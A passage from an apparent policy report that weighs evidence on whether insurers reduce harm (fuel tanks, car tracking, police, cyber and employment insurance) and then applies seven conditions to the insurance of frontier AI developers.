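By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its gasoline tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 its station owners needed private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this change to test whether stations leak less when their insurer bases premiums on risk. It compared the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

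The private insurers based their prices on facts that an owner could document, such as the tank's age and material, the number of walls, and any previous leaks at the site. Zurich, for example, charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. In 1997, one of three insurers refused to cover a typical set of bare steel tanks from 1975.

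These differences were large enough to affect an owner's decisions. A station with three single-walled tanks that were 25 years old could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early. Yin and colleagues estimated that doing the work a year sooner would cost the owner about $2,700. A public company, by contrast, would hardly notice a surcharge for weak governance.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
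|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules gave owners until 1998 to protect older tanks against corrosion. They fell most in Michigan, where the yearly rate dropped by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than in Illinois, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this difference amounted to more than 3,000 leaks avoided over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

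The number of leaks avoided depends on how Michigan is compared with Illinois. Michigan started with more leaks and older tanks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 sites. The actual rate was 27% lower, which works out at roughly 2,000 fewer leaks over eight years. By either method, the reduction is more than a fifth.

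About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open. These stations reduced their number of tanks by 16%, while the number in Illinois barely changed. The other half came from stations that closed. The stations Michigan lost had leaked more often, although it did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois.

Yin and colleagues doubt that many owners with private insurance hid leaks to keep their premiums down. An owner who failed to report a suspected leak could be fined $11,000 a day, state inspectors visited 30% to 40% of Michigan's sites each year, and anyone buying a station would normally test the soil first.

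A bigger problem is that only one of the three states changed its system. The study's margins of error allow for wrongly recorded leaks, but not for the possibility that something else changed in Michigan at about the same time. Yin and colleagues wanted researchers to repeat the study in the nine other states that had since closed their funds.

### Cars

Car insurers try to make vehicles and drivers safer. American insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit that crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect people. Because the industry shares the cost, no insurer has to pay alone for research that also helps its rivals. Ben-Shahar and Logue say in the Cato Institute article that the ratings help buyers choose safer cars, encourage manufacturers to improve their designs, and are often stricter than the government's.

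This plausibly saves lives, since a crash test measures protection directly and a manufacturer can lose sales over a bad result. But Ben-Shahar and Logue do not estimate how many, and manufacturers also have to satisfy government regulators.

There are better figures for drivers. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2019) studied a large commercial insurer that invited new customers to plug a tracking device into their cars for up to six months. Those who drove well could get a discount later. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016.

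Safer drivers were more likely to accept the monitoring device, so comparing drivers with and without it would exaggerate its effect. Jin and Vasserman instead compared the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring, and adjusted for changes among drivers who were never monitored. They found that drivers were about 30% safer while monitored, which accounted for 64% of the difference in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers during the first six months. The rest of the difference arose because safer drivers had signed up.

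The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) reports that drivers made 30% fewer claims during monitoring than in later periods, so the improvement seems to have faded once monitoring ended. If drivers kept some of their better habits, monitoring did more good than the 30% suggests, because that figure measures only the difference between the two periods.

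Zhu (2017) used sensor data from a similar program and also found that customers drove more safely after they joined. According to Jin and Vasserman, the later version of that research found reductions in several kinds of unsafe driving but not in how much people drove.

Few customers accepted monitoring. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would have paid $93 to avoid it, because of the loss of privacy or the extra effort. They also predict that if the law made the insurer share its data with competitors, it would offer drivers less to sign up, because rivals would share the benefits, and many fewer drivers would accept.

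#### Whether car insurance causes deaths

The tracking study compares insured drivers with each other, so it does not show whether insurance as a whole makes the roads safer. There is evidence that insurance makes them more dangerous. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many of them made car insurance compulsory.

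In a 2003 working paper, Cohen and Dehejia studied changes in insurance caused by new compulsory insurance laws. A simple correlation between insurance and deaths could mislead, because more drivers might buy insurance in states with dangerous roads. They reported that the laws lowered the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%, and that each one-point drop in that share led to about 2% more deaths. They attributed the increase to moral hazard among people who bought insurance only because the law required it.

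Together, those two figures imply that a compulsory insurance law should raise deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia estimated the laws' effect on deaths directly, their main estimate was slightly negative and not statistically significant. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law, which would hide some of the harm. The data on uninsured drivers also begin six years later than the data on deaths, so the estimates may cover different years. These findings are a reason to worry about moral hazard, but they do not establish that compulsory insurance increased deaths.

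Two other findings support this. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that laws limiting an injured person's right to sue the driver at fault raised traffic deaths by about 6%, which suggests that drivers respond to liability. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found that deaths were higher where states had raised the minimum insurance a driver must carry.

These results are compatible with Jin and Vasserman's. For most of the twentieth century, an insurer could see a driver's age, car and past accidents, but not how the person drove day to day. The tracking device let the insurer see this, and drivers took more care while they were monitored.

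### Police departments

Police liability insurance covers towns against lawsuits over shootings, beatings, car chases and false arrests. Small and medium-sized towns usually buy it from a commercial insurer or join a pool they own with other local governments. Large cities often pay their own claims.

John Rappaport, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found that these insurers have told police departments to rewrite their policies on matters such as the use of force, sent officers for training, and in some cases demanded that a town dismiss someone. According to Carrier Management (2016), an insurance trade publication, he called liability insurance a "neglected backdoor route to police reform."

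Insurers can make these demands because a small town may be unable to pay a large judgment and may have few other places to buy coverage. In 2010 the insurance pool that covered Maywood, California, dropped the city after a long series of claims, many against its police. Maywood closed its police department and hired the county sheriff to patrol the city.

Police officers, like corporate directors, almost never pay damages themselves, and their conduct also depends on judgment and culture. Yet the insurers that cover police did interfere in how their customers were run. It probably helps that a town's leaders have to fit a higher premium into a small budget, and that the insurer's demands fall on the police officers and not on the leaders.

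Insurers can easily check a police department's written policies, training records and past claims, but not what an officer does when there are no witnesses. A department could adopt a model policy on the use of force and ignore it.

Police insurers also overlook some precautions they could check. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016), Rappaport wrote that, as far as he knew, insurers did not charge more when a department failed to videotape interrogations, even though recordings can help prevent false confessions. Police policies traditionally cover acts committed during the policy year, no matter when the lawsuit is filed. A wrongful conviction may take decades to come to light, so better interrogations save the insurer little money in the near term. Rappaport suggested that regulators could draw up a list of practices for insurers to consider when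 setting rates.

Rappaport (2016) wrote a companion article about where insurance probably has a weak or even harmful effect on policing. One reason to expect such effects is that insurers care about payouts. An illegal search that injures nobody may not lead to a lawsuit, in which case the insurer has no financial reason to prevent the next one.

Rappaport's research is good evidence that insurers can force a police department to change. It does not establish how many shootings, injuries or false arrests insurers have prevented. To measure that, researchers would need to follow departments before and after an insurer imposed conditions and compare them with similar departments that faced none. They would also need to count these incidents directly rather than rely on claims, because claims could fall if a department became better at defending lawsuits.

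### Abraham and Schwarcz's objection

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue against the idea that insurers generally reduce harm. They accept that insurers take steps to limit moral hazard. But insurance itself creates that moral hazard, so an insurer that removes part of it may only be undoing some of the harm that insurance caused. In their view, an insurer deserves credit for preventing harm only if there is less of it than there would have been without insurance, which they think seldom happens.

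In the earlier example of a firm with $160 million in assets, the deductible halved the risk of an accident compared with full insurance at a flat premium, but the risk was still twice as high as when the firm had no insurance.

Abraham and Schwarcz do not rule out that insurance can pass this test, but they are skeptical of proposals to use it against newer problems, including police misconduct, gun violence, cyberattacks and harm from AI.

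Trout, who is more optimistic about insurance, cites their article for several ways insurers fail. Insurers charge too little to win customers, do not cooperate with one another, and encourage customers to complete checklists or conceal information that might hurt them in court. This last failure is a particular danger with police departments, where a written policy can help win a lawsuit without changing how officers behave.

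Their distinction also weakens the two cases with the best measurements. In Michigan, private insurance replaced a state fund that charged the same price for every tank. That fund was also a form of insurance, and it probably made owners careless. The fall in leaks shows that pricing by risk prevents more leaks than a flat fee does, but not that tanks leaked less than they would have with no insurance. The tracking device study has the same limitation, since every driver in it was insured. Cohen and Dehejia tried to compare insured drivers with uninsured ones, and their result supports Abraham and Schwarcz.

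#### Replies to the objection

Trout replies that the world without insurance has problems too. An uninsured firm may be unable to pay the damages it owes, expect a government bailout, or be run by people who overestimate their luck. An insurer has room to improve on that, though Trout expects less room where accidents are small or injure the firm's own customers, because the market already punishes the firm for those accidents.

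This reply works well for gas stations. Many are small businesses, and Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) note in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that a serious leak can easily cost more to clean up than the station is worth. An uninsured owner could let the tanks rust and declare bankruptcy if they leaked. Yin and colleagues give this as the reason that fines do not deter small firms enough, and they also find that firms ignore government orders to manage the risk.

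So private insurance probably made stations safer than no insurance would have. An uninsured owner would still have had some reason to prevent leaks, because contaminated land is hard to sell. No one can check this in Michigan, since federal rules required stations to have some form of cover.

The reply works less well for cars. Drivers often can't pay for a serious accident, but they already have a powerful reason to avoid one because they could be hurt. Insurance removes part of their financial incentive to drive carefully, and before tracking devices, insurers had only crude information to use in replacing it.

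The objection applies less to the crash tests, because they change the design of the car and do not depend on the driver taking more care. If they lead manufacturers to build stronger cars, everyone who buys one benefits. The insurers' fire standards are similar. In both cases, insurers produced knowledge that other people could use, and it remains useful even if being insured makes a particular customer less careful.

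Even where Abraham and Schwarcz are right, comparing two kinds of insurance can help a government. If the law will require insurance anyway, it matters a great deal whether the insurer charges everyone the same price. But anyone proposing a new requirement has to meet a stricter test and show that customers are more careful with insurance than they would be without it.

### Which of the five cases survive

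| Case | Who owned the insurer | What the evidence compares | Does the claim of less harm survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory fire and boilers | Mill owners; investors | Periods before and after many changes | Yes, mainly on engineering grounds; the size is unknown |
| Nuclear power | Insurance companies; plant operators | Periods before and after many changes | Not as an effect of insurance alone |
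| Fuel tanks | Commercial insurers | Risk-based insurance with a flat-price state fund | Yes, against the state fund; probably against no insurance |
| Cars | Commercial insurers | Monitored with unmonitored driving by insured people | Yes for monitoring, while it lasts; no for car insurance in general |
| Police | Commercial insurers; groups of towns | No measured comparison of harm | Not yet; only the power to demand changes |

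The fuel tank study provides the strongest evidence of the five cases. It has a clear comparison, a large effect and a believable explanation, although it covers only one state that changed its system. The tracking study has better data on individuals, but its result is narrower because it covers only volunteers over six months.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many fires or explosions factory and boiler insurers prevented, but an inspector who finds a cracked boiler and has it repaired has very likely prevented an accident. We can be much less confident that a police department's new policy prevents harm, because the insurer cannot see whether officers follow it.

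The insurers in the surviving cases could all check the source of the danger directly, by looking at a boiler plate, a tank's age or a record of hard braking. Directors and officers insurers had nothing comparable to inspect. Ownership does not separate the successes from the failures, since customers owned the factory mutuals, investors owned the boiler company and commercial insurers covered the fuel tanks.

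Station owners also had little chance to escape scrutiny, because every insurer wanted to know how old their tanks were and the law required them to have cover. Drivers, however, could refuse the tracking device and still buy insurance, and most did.

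## Comparing with cyber and employment insurance, where results were mixed

Directors and officers insurers mostly leave their customers alone after selling a policy. Insurers that cover hacking or workplace discrimination do much more, including requiring safeguards, training managers and supplying lawyers. But an insurer saves money whenever it pays less in claims, and lawyers can sometimes reduce those payments without preventing any harm.

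Cyber insurance pays a company's costs after hackers break into its computers or steal its data. Global premiums reached nearly $15 billion in 2024, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. The market grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people when their personal information was stolen. Many of those people sued, and insurers began to cover the legal costs. Later policies also covered ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

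In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would find out which security measures worked and charge less to companies that used them, as fire insurers had done with sprinklers.

### Why insurers learned so little about security

Daniel Schwarcz, Abraham's co-author, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that cyber insurance helps companies cover the costs of attacks and avoid liability, but does little to make their computers more secure. They base this on the market's history and on what people in the market say about their work, not on a comparison of break-ins at insured and uninsured companies.

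Before selling a policy, most insurers send the company a long questionnaire. It asks whether the company encrypts its data, updates its software regularly and uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. An honest "yes" can still mislead the insurer. A company that uses multi-factor authentication may have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts, and a hacker could get in through any one of them.

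In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued a customer, the electronics manufacturer International Control Services, after a ransomware attack on the company. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication to protect its servers, but Travelers said the authentication protected only the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, so Travelers avoided the claim, but it had discovered the gap only after the attack.

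Insurers would learn more from a technical inspection, but most lack the expertise to do one. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that brokers and customers press insurers to keep assessments light, and insurers that refuse may lose business. The same pressure discouraged directors and officers insurers from asking hard questions.

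Insurers also had little data. For years the law required companies to report thefts of personal information but not most other attacks, and companies had good reasons not to disclose those. The data also went out of date quickly because hackers change their methods when companies improve their defenses, whereas a steel fuel tank corrodes in much the same way every year.

Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, which they can easily check, so a company that spends money on security gets little or no reduction in its premium.

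### Why nobody writes the report

An insurer could still learn from each break-in by finding out how the hackers got in. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers often hinder this. It drew on 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the investigators who examine computers after an attack.

A company that discovers a break-in to its computer systems often calls the number on its insurance policy, which may connect it to a law firm. The law firm then contracts with the investigators so that the company can argue that their findings are part of confidential legal advice. In 2020 a federal court rejected that argument and ordered the bank Capital One to give its investigators' report to customers who were suing it. After the ruling, many lawyers decided it was safer not to have a report written.

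None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Lawyers who specialized in security breaches and got much of their work from insurers were particularly likely to want nothing in writing. Lawyers also often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and one investigator had learned never to criticize a client's security in writing, even if the client used a password as weak as "passw0rd".

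Insurers almost never saw written findings. A broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but would not let them take photos. One underwriter who rebuilt an insurer's approach to ransomware after heavy losses in 2020 said the new approach came "from my understanding and not from real data".

Insurers tolerate this partly because they pay for the lawsuit as well as the break-in. Suppose a written report would add $200,000 to the expected cost of a lawsuit, but its lessons would prevent $1 million of losses at other companies. An insurer with a tenth of the market, whose policies cover those losses in full, would save $100,000 but pay $200,000 more for the lawsuit. It is therefore better off without the report, even though everyone together would gain $800,000 from it.

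Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that these interviews have the same limits as Baker and Griffith's. But the lawyers were describing their own work, and the investigators and insurers confirmed their account. There were also signs of change, as some insurers had asked for reports on large claims and one had drafted a policy that would require them. The study did not measure how many later break-ins the missing reports might have prevented.

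In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout (2026) defends insurers on several points but agrees that lawyers are sometimes a better investment for an insurer than safety. He thinks only disclosure laws and clearer liability rules will change that.

### Ransomware and multi-factor authentication

Insurers did not expect the sharp rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. Their loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, reached about two-thirds in the United States in 2020 and 2021. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, and many insurers refused to cover companies that did not use multi-factor authentication.

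Directors and officers insurers had never demanded anything like the multi-factor authentication that cyber insurers required, even after Enron. Multi-factor authentication was much easier to demand than honest management, because engineers knew how it worked, it did not restrict what executives could do, and so many insurers wanted it that a company could not easily avoid it by switching insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that insurers might have spread it much earlier, and reduced the surge in ransomware, if competition for customers had not weakened their position. Several of the report's contributors work for insurers or for Trout's company, which sells services to insurers, but they are criticizing their own industry here.

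Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of someone taking over an account by about 99%. The benefit to a whole company seems to be much smaller. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the broker Marsh McLennan compared its customers' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that used multi-factor authentication everywhere it mattered were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Hackers can get in through outdated software instead, and some companies that answered "yes" may have missed a few accounts.

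More encouragingly for insurers, Marsh McLennan also found that companies that had "hardened" their systems, for example by switching off features they did not need, were almost six times less likely to suffer an attack. Careful companies probably do many other things well, so hardening may not explain the whole difference. Still, the answers helped predict attacks, which suggests that questionnaires are a poor but not useless source of information.

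The industry's loss ratio fell again after 2021, but that doesn't show that the new requirement prevented attacks. If an insurer with a 66% loss ratio doubles its prices and its claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 33%. Regulation also played a larger role after a 2021 cyberattack on a major American oil pipeline, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

Schwarcz and colleagues described the evidence that insurers improve security as "quite limited". The best test would be whether insured companies suffer fewer break-ins than similar companies without insurance. But a simple comparison would not show whether insurance made the difference, because companies that expect attacks are more likely to buy insurance and insurers turn away those with weak security. As with police departments, researchers would need to compare companies before and after an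 insurer imposed a requirement.

Trout argues that cyber insurers have recently started to solve their information problem. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, and some get data from the cloud companies that run those systems. This is the kind of monitoring that Baker and Griffith looked for and did not find. A scan can detect an outdated server months before the next renewal, but it is less likely to show whether staff would ignore a warning.

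Insurers may find it harder to keep up these demands now that prices are falling. The rating agency AM Best found that the American loss ratio rose 4.3 percentage points in 2025, to 53.0%, according to Reinsurance News. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row. The loss ratio could have risen without attacks doing more damage, because a price cut of about 8% would have raised it by the same amount if claims had stayed the same.

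Lawsuits are also becoming more important again. AM Best reported a rise in claims from third parties, meaning people other than the insured company. Insurance Journal (2026) describes claims data from the insurer Chubb showing that the average claim became much more expensive for large companies, partly because of lawsuits over privacy and data breaches. As lawsuits account for more of insurers' costs, insurers have more reason to spend on lawyers.

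### Accurate in total, but not for each company

Trout also argues that cyber insurers have priced the risk well across their customers as a whole. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread around the world and caused about $60 million and $3 billion in insured losses, respectively. The industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4%, lower than in previous years. Trout blames the ratio's jump in 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, when employees suddenly had to work from home and hackers took advantage of the confusion.

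The 2017 figure is weak evidence. Trout himself says that insurers usually aim for a ratio of 40% to 60%, and that anything below 40% suggests they charged too much. Much of the damage from NotPetya also fell on other kinds of insurance. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies, which do not count towards the cyber ratio. The pandemic cannot fully explain the later losses, because Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the ransomware surge to 2019.

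Trout's broader point is more convincing. Cyber insurance has been profitable in most years, and the 2025 ratio of 53.0% was well within the range Trout considers normal. Insurers have also protected themselves by limiting or excluding coverage for the largest disasters. They evidently know roughly how much to charge their customers as a group.

That knowledge does little to make any one company safer. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies with the same revenue in the same industry. Half have good security and cost the insurer an average of $20,000 each a year in claims. The other half have poor security and cost $60,000 each. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges every company $80,000. It collects $80 million and pays out $40 million, for a loss ratio of 50%, in the middle of Trout's range.

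One of the careless companies could now spend $15,000 a year to become as secure as the careful ones, which would save the insurer $40,000. But the average claim across the group would fall by only $40, and if the insurer passed this on at the same loss ratio, the company's premium would fall by $80. That saving gives the company almost no reason to spend the $15,000.

The company still has other reasons to prevent attacks, because insurance leaves it with much of the damage. Trout and colleagues cite a finding that insurance covers only 28% of the losses from an average breach at an insured business. Moral hazard should therefore be weaker here than in directors and officers insurance, which often pays for most of a settlement. But the insurer also has less reason to prevent attacks. If a safeguard costs $50,000 and prevents $100,000 of expected losses, an insurer that bears 28% of them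 saves only $28,000.

Crude prices can still influence how much risky business a company does. Economists distinguish the care a company takes from its level of activity, as with how carefully someone drives and how many miles they cover. Suppose one of the companies in the example wants to start a service that would double its size and its premium. The service would earn a profit of $50,000 a year before insurance but add $80,000 to the premium, so the company drops the plan. Trout considers this a real benefit wherever competition pushes companies to expand a dangerous activity too quickly.

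This benefit is imprecise, however, because a careful company pays the same $80,000 and may abandon a service that would have been safe. The premium also has to depend on what creates the danger. A premium based on revenue does not rise when a company collects far more personal data without increasing its revenue, even though the data adds to the risk.

### Employment insurance and the well-documented employer

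Employment practices insurance covers employers when workers sue them over discrimination, harassment or wrongful dismissal. Shauhin Talesh, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, studied it by attending industry conferences, interviewing people there, and reading policies and loss prevention manuals. His article *Legal Intermediaries* (2015) describes insurers that gave customers model handbooks, trained their managers, reviewed their personnel procedures and ran hotlines that gave legal advice. LaCroix had struggled to interest companies in services like these.

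Much of the advice was about avoiding or winning lawsuits. Talesh found that insurers encouraged employers to follow formal procedures and keep careful records, and paid less attention to whether the workplace was free of discrimination. He thought these services sometimes made workplaces fairer and sometimes only made employers easier to defend.

The same advice can prevent unfair treatment or help conceal it. Suppose a manager wants to dismiss a 58-year-old worker, and the hotline tells him to give her written warnings first. If she is doing a bad job, the warnings give her a chance to improve and may prevent an unfair dismissal. But if he just wants someone younger, the warnings create a file that makes age discrimination harder to prove.

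American law also gives insurers a reason to favor procedures. The Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that an employer can defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it took reasonable steps to prevent and correct harassment and that the worker unreasonably failed to use them. A formal complaints procedure helps establish this defense, so it can save an insurer money even if few workers trust it.

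Such procedures may not reduce harassment. The sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev followed 805 American companies over 32 years in *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019). Women often leave their jobs after being harassed, so Dobbin and Kalev used the share of women in management as an indirect measure of harassment. That share tended to fall after companies introduced grievance procedures, and to rise after they trained managers to notice trouble and intervene. The study did not cover insurance, but an insurer that recommended both would have been right about the training and possibly wrong about the grievance procedures.

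Talesh's research shows that insurers have a motive to teach employers legal defense and that they do teach it. Because he did not study how much discrimination followed, his research cannot show whether workers at insured companies were better or worse off.

### Less harm, fewer successful claims or smaller insured losses

An insurer may not care which of these it gets. In an invented example, a group of companies causes $10 million of harm a year. Victims win $4 million of that in claims, and the insurer pays $3 million after retentions and exclusions.

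| What the insurer does (amounts in $ million) | Harm | Successful claims | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Requires a safeguard that prevents half the accidents | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Hires lawyers who defeat half the claims | 10 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Excludes half the losses it used to cover | 10 | 4 | 1.5 |

A safeguard that prevents half the accidents and lawyers who defeat half the claims would each save the insurer $1.5 million. If the safeguard costs the insurer $1 million and the lawyers cost $500,000, it will choose the lawyers first, although only the safeguard prevents any harm. It would then have little reason to add the safeguard, which would save only another $750,000 with half the claims already defeated, less than it costs.

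The exclusion leaves the companies to pay more of their own losses, which may make them more careful. The lawyers do the opposite, because they reduce the total that the companies and the insurer owe. Some of the claims they defeat may have no merit, and defeating those leaves nobody worse off, but we can't tell from a lower claims total how many were meritless.

Judging an insurance scheme therefore requires a count of harm that does not depend on claims. Michigan had such a count for fuel tank leaks, because station owners had to report them to the state. The United States had nothing similar for most cyberattacks. In 2022, Congress passed a law to make operators of critical infrastructure report them, ten years after the Department of Homeland Security had asked how to help the cyber insurance market grow.

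## Testing AI developers against the conditions that mattered

Insurers reduced accidents most clearly where they could inspect the danger and knew how to remove it, as with old fuel tanks and cracked boilers. They did little about misconduct by company directors. A frontier AI developer resembles both cases, because engineers can test its models but its managers decide when a model is safe enough to release.

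An insurer can improve a company's conduct only if the company would otherwise take too little care, so in his 2025 article Trout first looks for reasons why it would. He then considers whether the type of customer, risk, insurer and market would let insurers do anything about it. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to profit from a market in AI insurance. He did the research before he joined, with support from two nonprofits, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

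### How much room there is for improvement

Trout finds several reasons to expect frontier developers to take too little care. They are racing for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars, and a company that stops for more tests may fall behind. A developer pays for all of its safety research, but its rivals can copy much of the result. An AI accident like Three Mile Island would turn the public against the whole industry, so each developer benefits from the others' care and is tempted to let them pay for it. The developer most willing to race ahead is also likely to underestimate the danger most.

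An insurer that covered several developers would have better incentives. It would gain from safety research at every company it insured, and it would lose nothing if a customer released a model a month late.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged some of this pressure in October 2026, in the filing that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a warning that delaying a model for more testing could hurt the company's competitive position. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes another warning, that models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so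 the filing is better evidence of what Anthropic considers possible than of what its managers expect.

The usual argument for compulsory insurance, that the company could not pay for the harm it caused, has become weaker for the leading developers. Trout tested it with a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers would cover for one company. In mid-2025 he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much, but that Anthropic and OpenAI might not be able to. Anthropic has since become much richer. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, says that the company has $131 billion on hand, of which $20 billion is about 15%.

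The money may be gone by the time victims sue, because Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. A catastrophe could also cost far more than $20 billion. Trout puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at about $16 trillion, which neither a developer nor an insurer could pay. For losses that insurers could cover, the richest developers already have a reason to be careful, and a policy that paid for those losses would weaken that reason. To meet Abraham and Schwarcz's test, the insurer would then have to increase the developer's care by more than the policy reduced it.

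Insolvency was only part of Trout's argument. He thought that competition, shared research and overconfidence distorted developers' decisions more, and all three can affect a company with plenty of cash.

### Seven conditions for success

Judging by the industries where insurers succeeded or failed, seven conditions seem to decide whether an insurer can use this room for improvement. The table scores each industry on each condition. "Monitored drivers" are the volunteers who let an insurer track their driving.

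| Condition | Directors and officers | Factories and boilers | Nuclear power | Fuel tanks | Monitored drivers | Police | Cyber | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer wants supervision | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| One insurer or pool has a large stake | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| The insurer can observe dangerous conduct | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
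| Known safeguards work | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Losses are frequent enough to teach, or large enough to force study in advance | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| It is clear who must pay | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| The buyer cannot easily avoid the insurer | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
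| Did insurers reduce harm? | No sign of it | Very likely | Unclear | Yes, compared with a flat price | Yes, while monitored | Not measured | Little evidence | Untested |

These scores are judgments, and another reader could reasonably score several differently. The conditions also tend to occur together, so eight industries are too few to tell which matter most. But in all three cases with good evidence of less harm, the insurer had a large stake, could see the danger and knew what to ask for. The buyer's attitude seems to have mattered less when the buyer could not avoid insurance. Mill owners wanted inspectors, but gas station owners put up with questions about their tanks because the law required them to have cover.

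Frontier AI does not get a clear "yes" on any condition.

### How much of the risk insurers hold

Developers can buy some insurance, but much less than they might owe. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The small companies that specialize in AI insurance offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

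Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors cost $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not pay for all of it, and the news site Semafor said that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that Anthropic now tells investors its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also warns in its IPO filing that a catastrophe could be too large or too unfamiliar for all insurers together to cover.

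A hypothetical example shows how such limits weaken an insurer's motive to prevent accidents. A developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs $20 billion, and an inspection program would halve that chance, saving $100 million a year in expected losses. Insurers with a combined limit of $300 million would save only $1.5 million of that, too little to fund much inspection. If the developer could pay the losses above the limit, it would save the other $98.5 million and so have far more reason than its insurers to start the program.

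Insurers keep their limits low partly because a single faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. A fire insurer can cover a thousand factories because it expects few of them to burn in the same year, but a thousand businesses that use the same AI model may all make claims in the same week.

Many insurers are also preparing to stop covering AI under ordinary policies. General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued a generative AI exclusion for these policies that took effect in January 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites an April report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion. AIG, for example, has said it does not currently plan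 to use its exclusion.

Even without these new clauses, most catastrophes would be uninsured. Trout reports that brokers expected existing policies to pay for most AI losses so far, such as those from a chatbot's false statements. But he considers it almost certain that the same policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers therefore stand to lose mainly from small accidents, where Trout thinks they are least needed.

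### How easily developers can avoid an insurer

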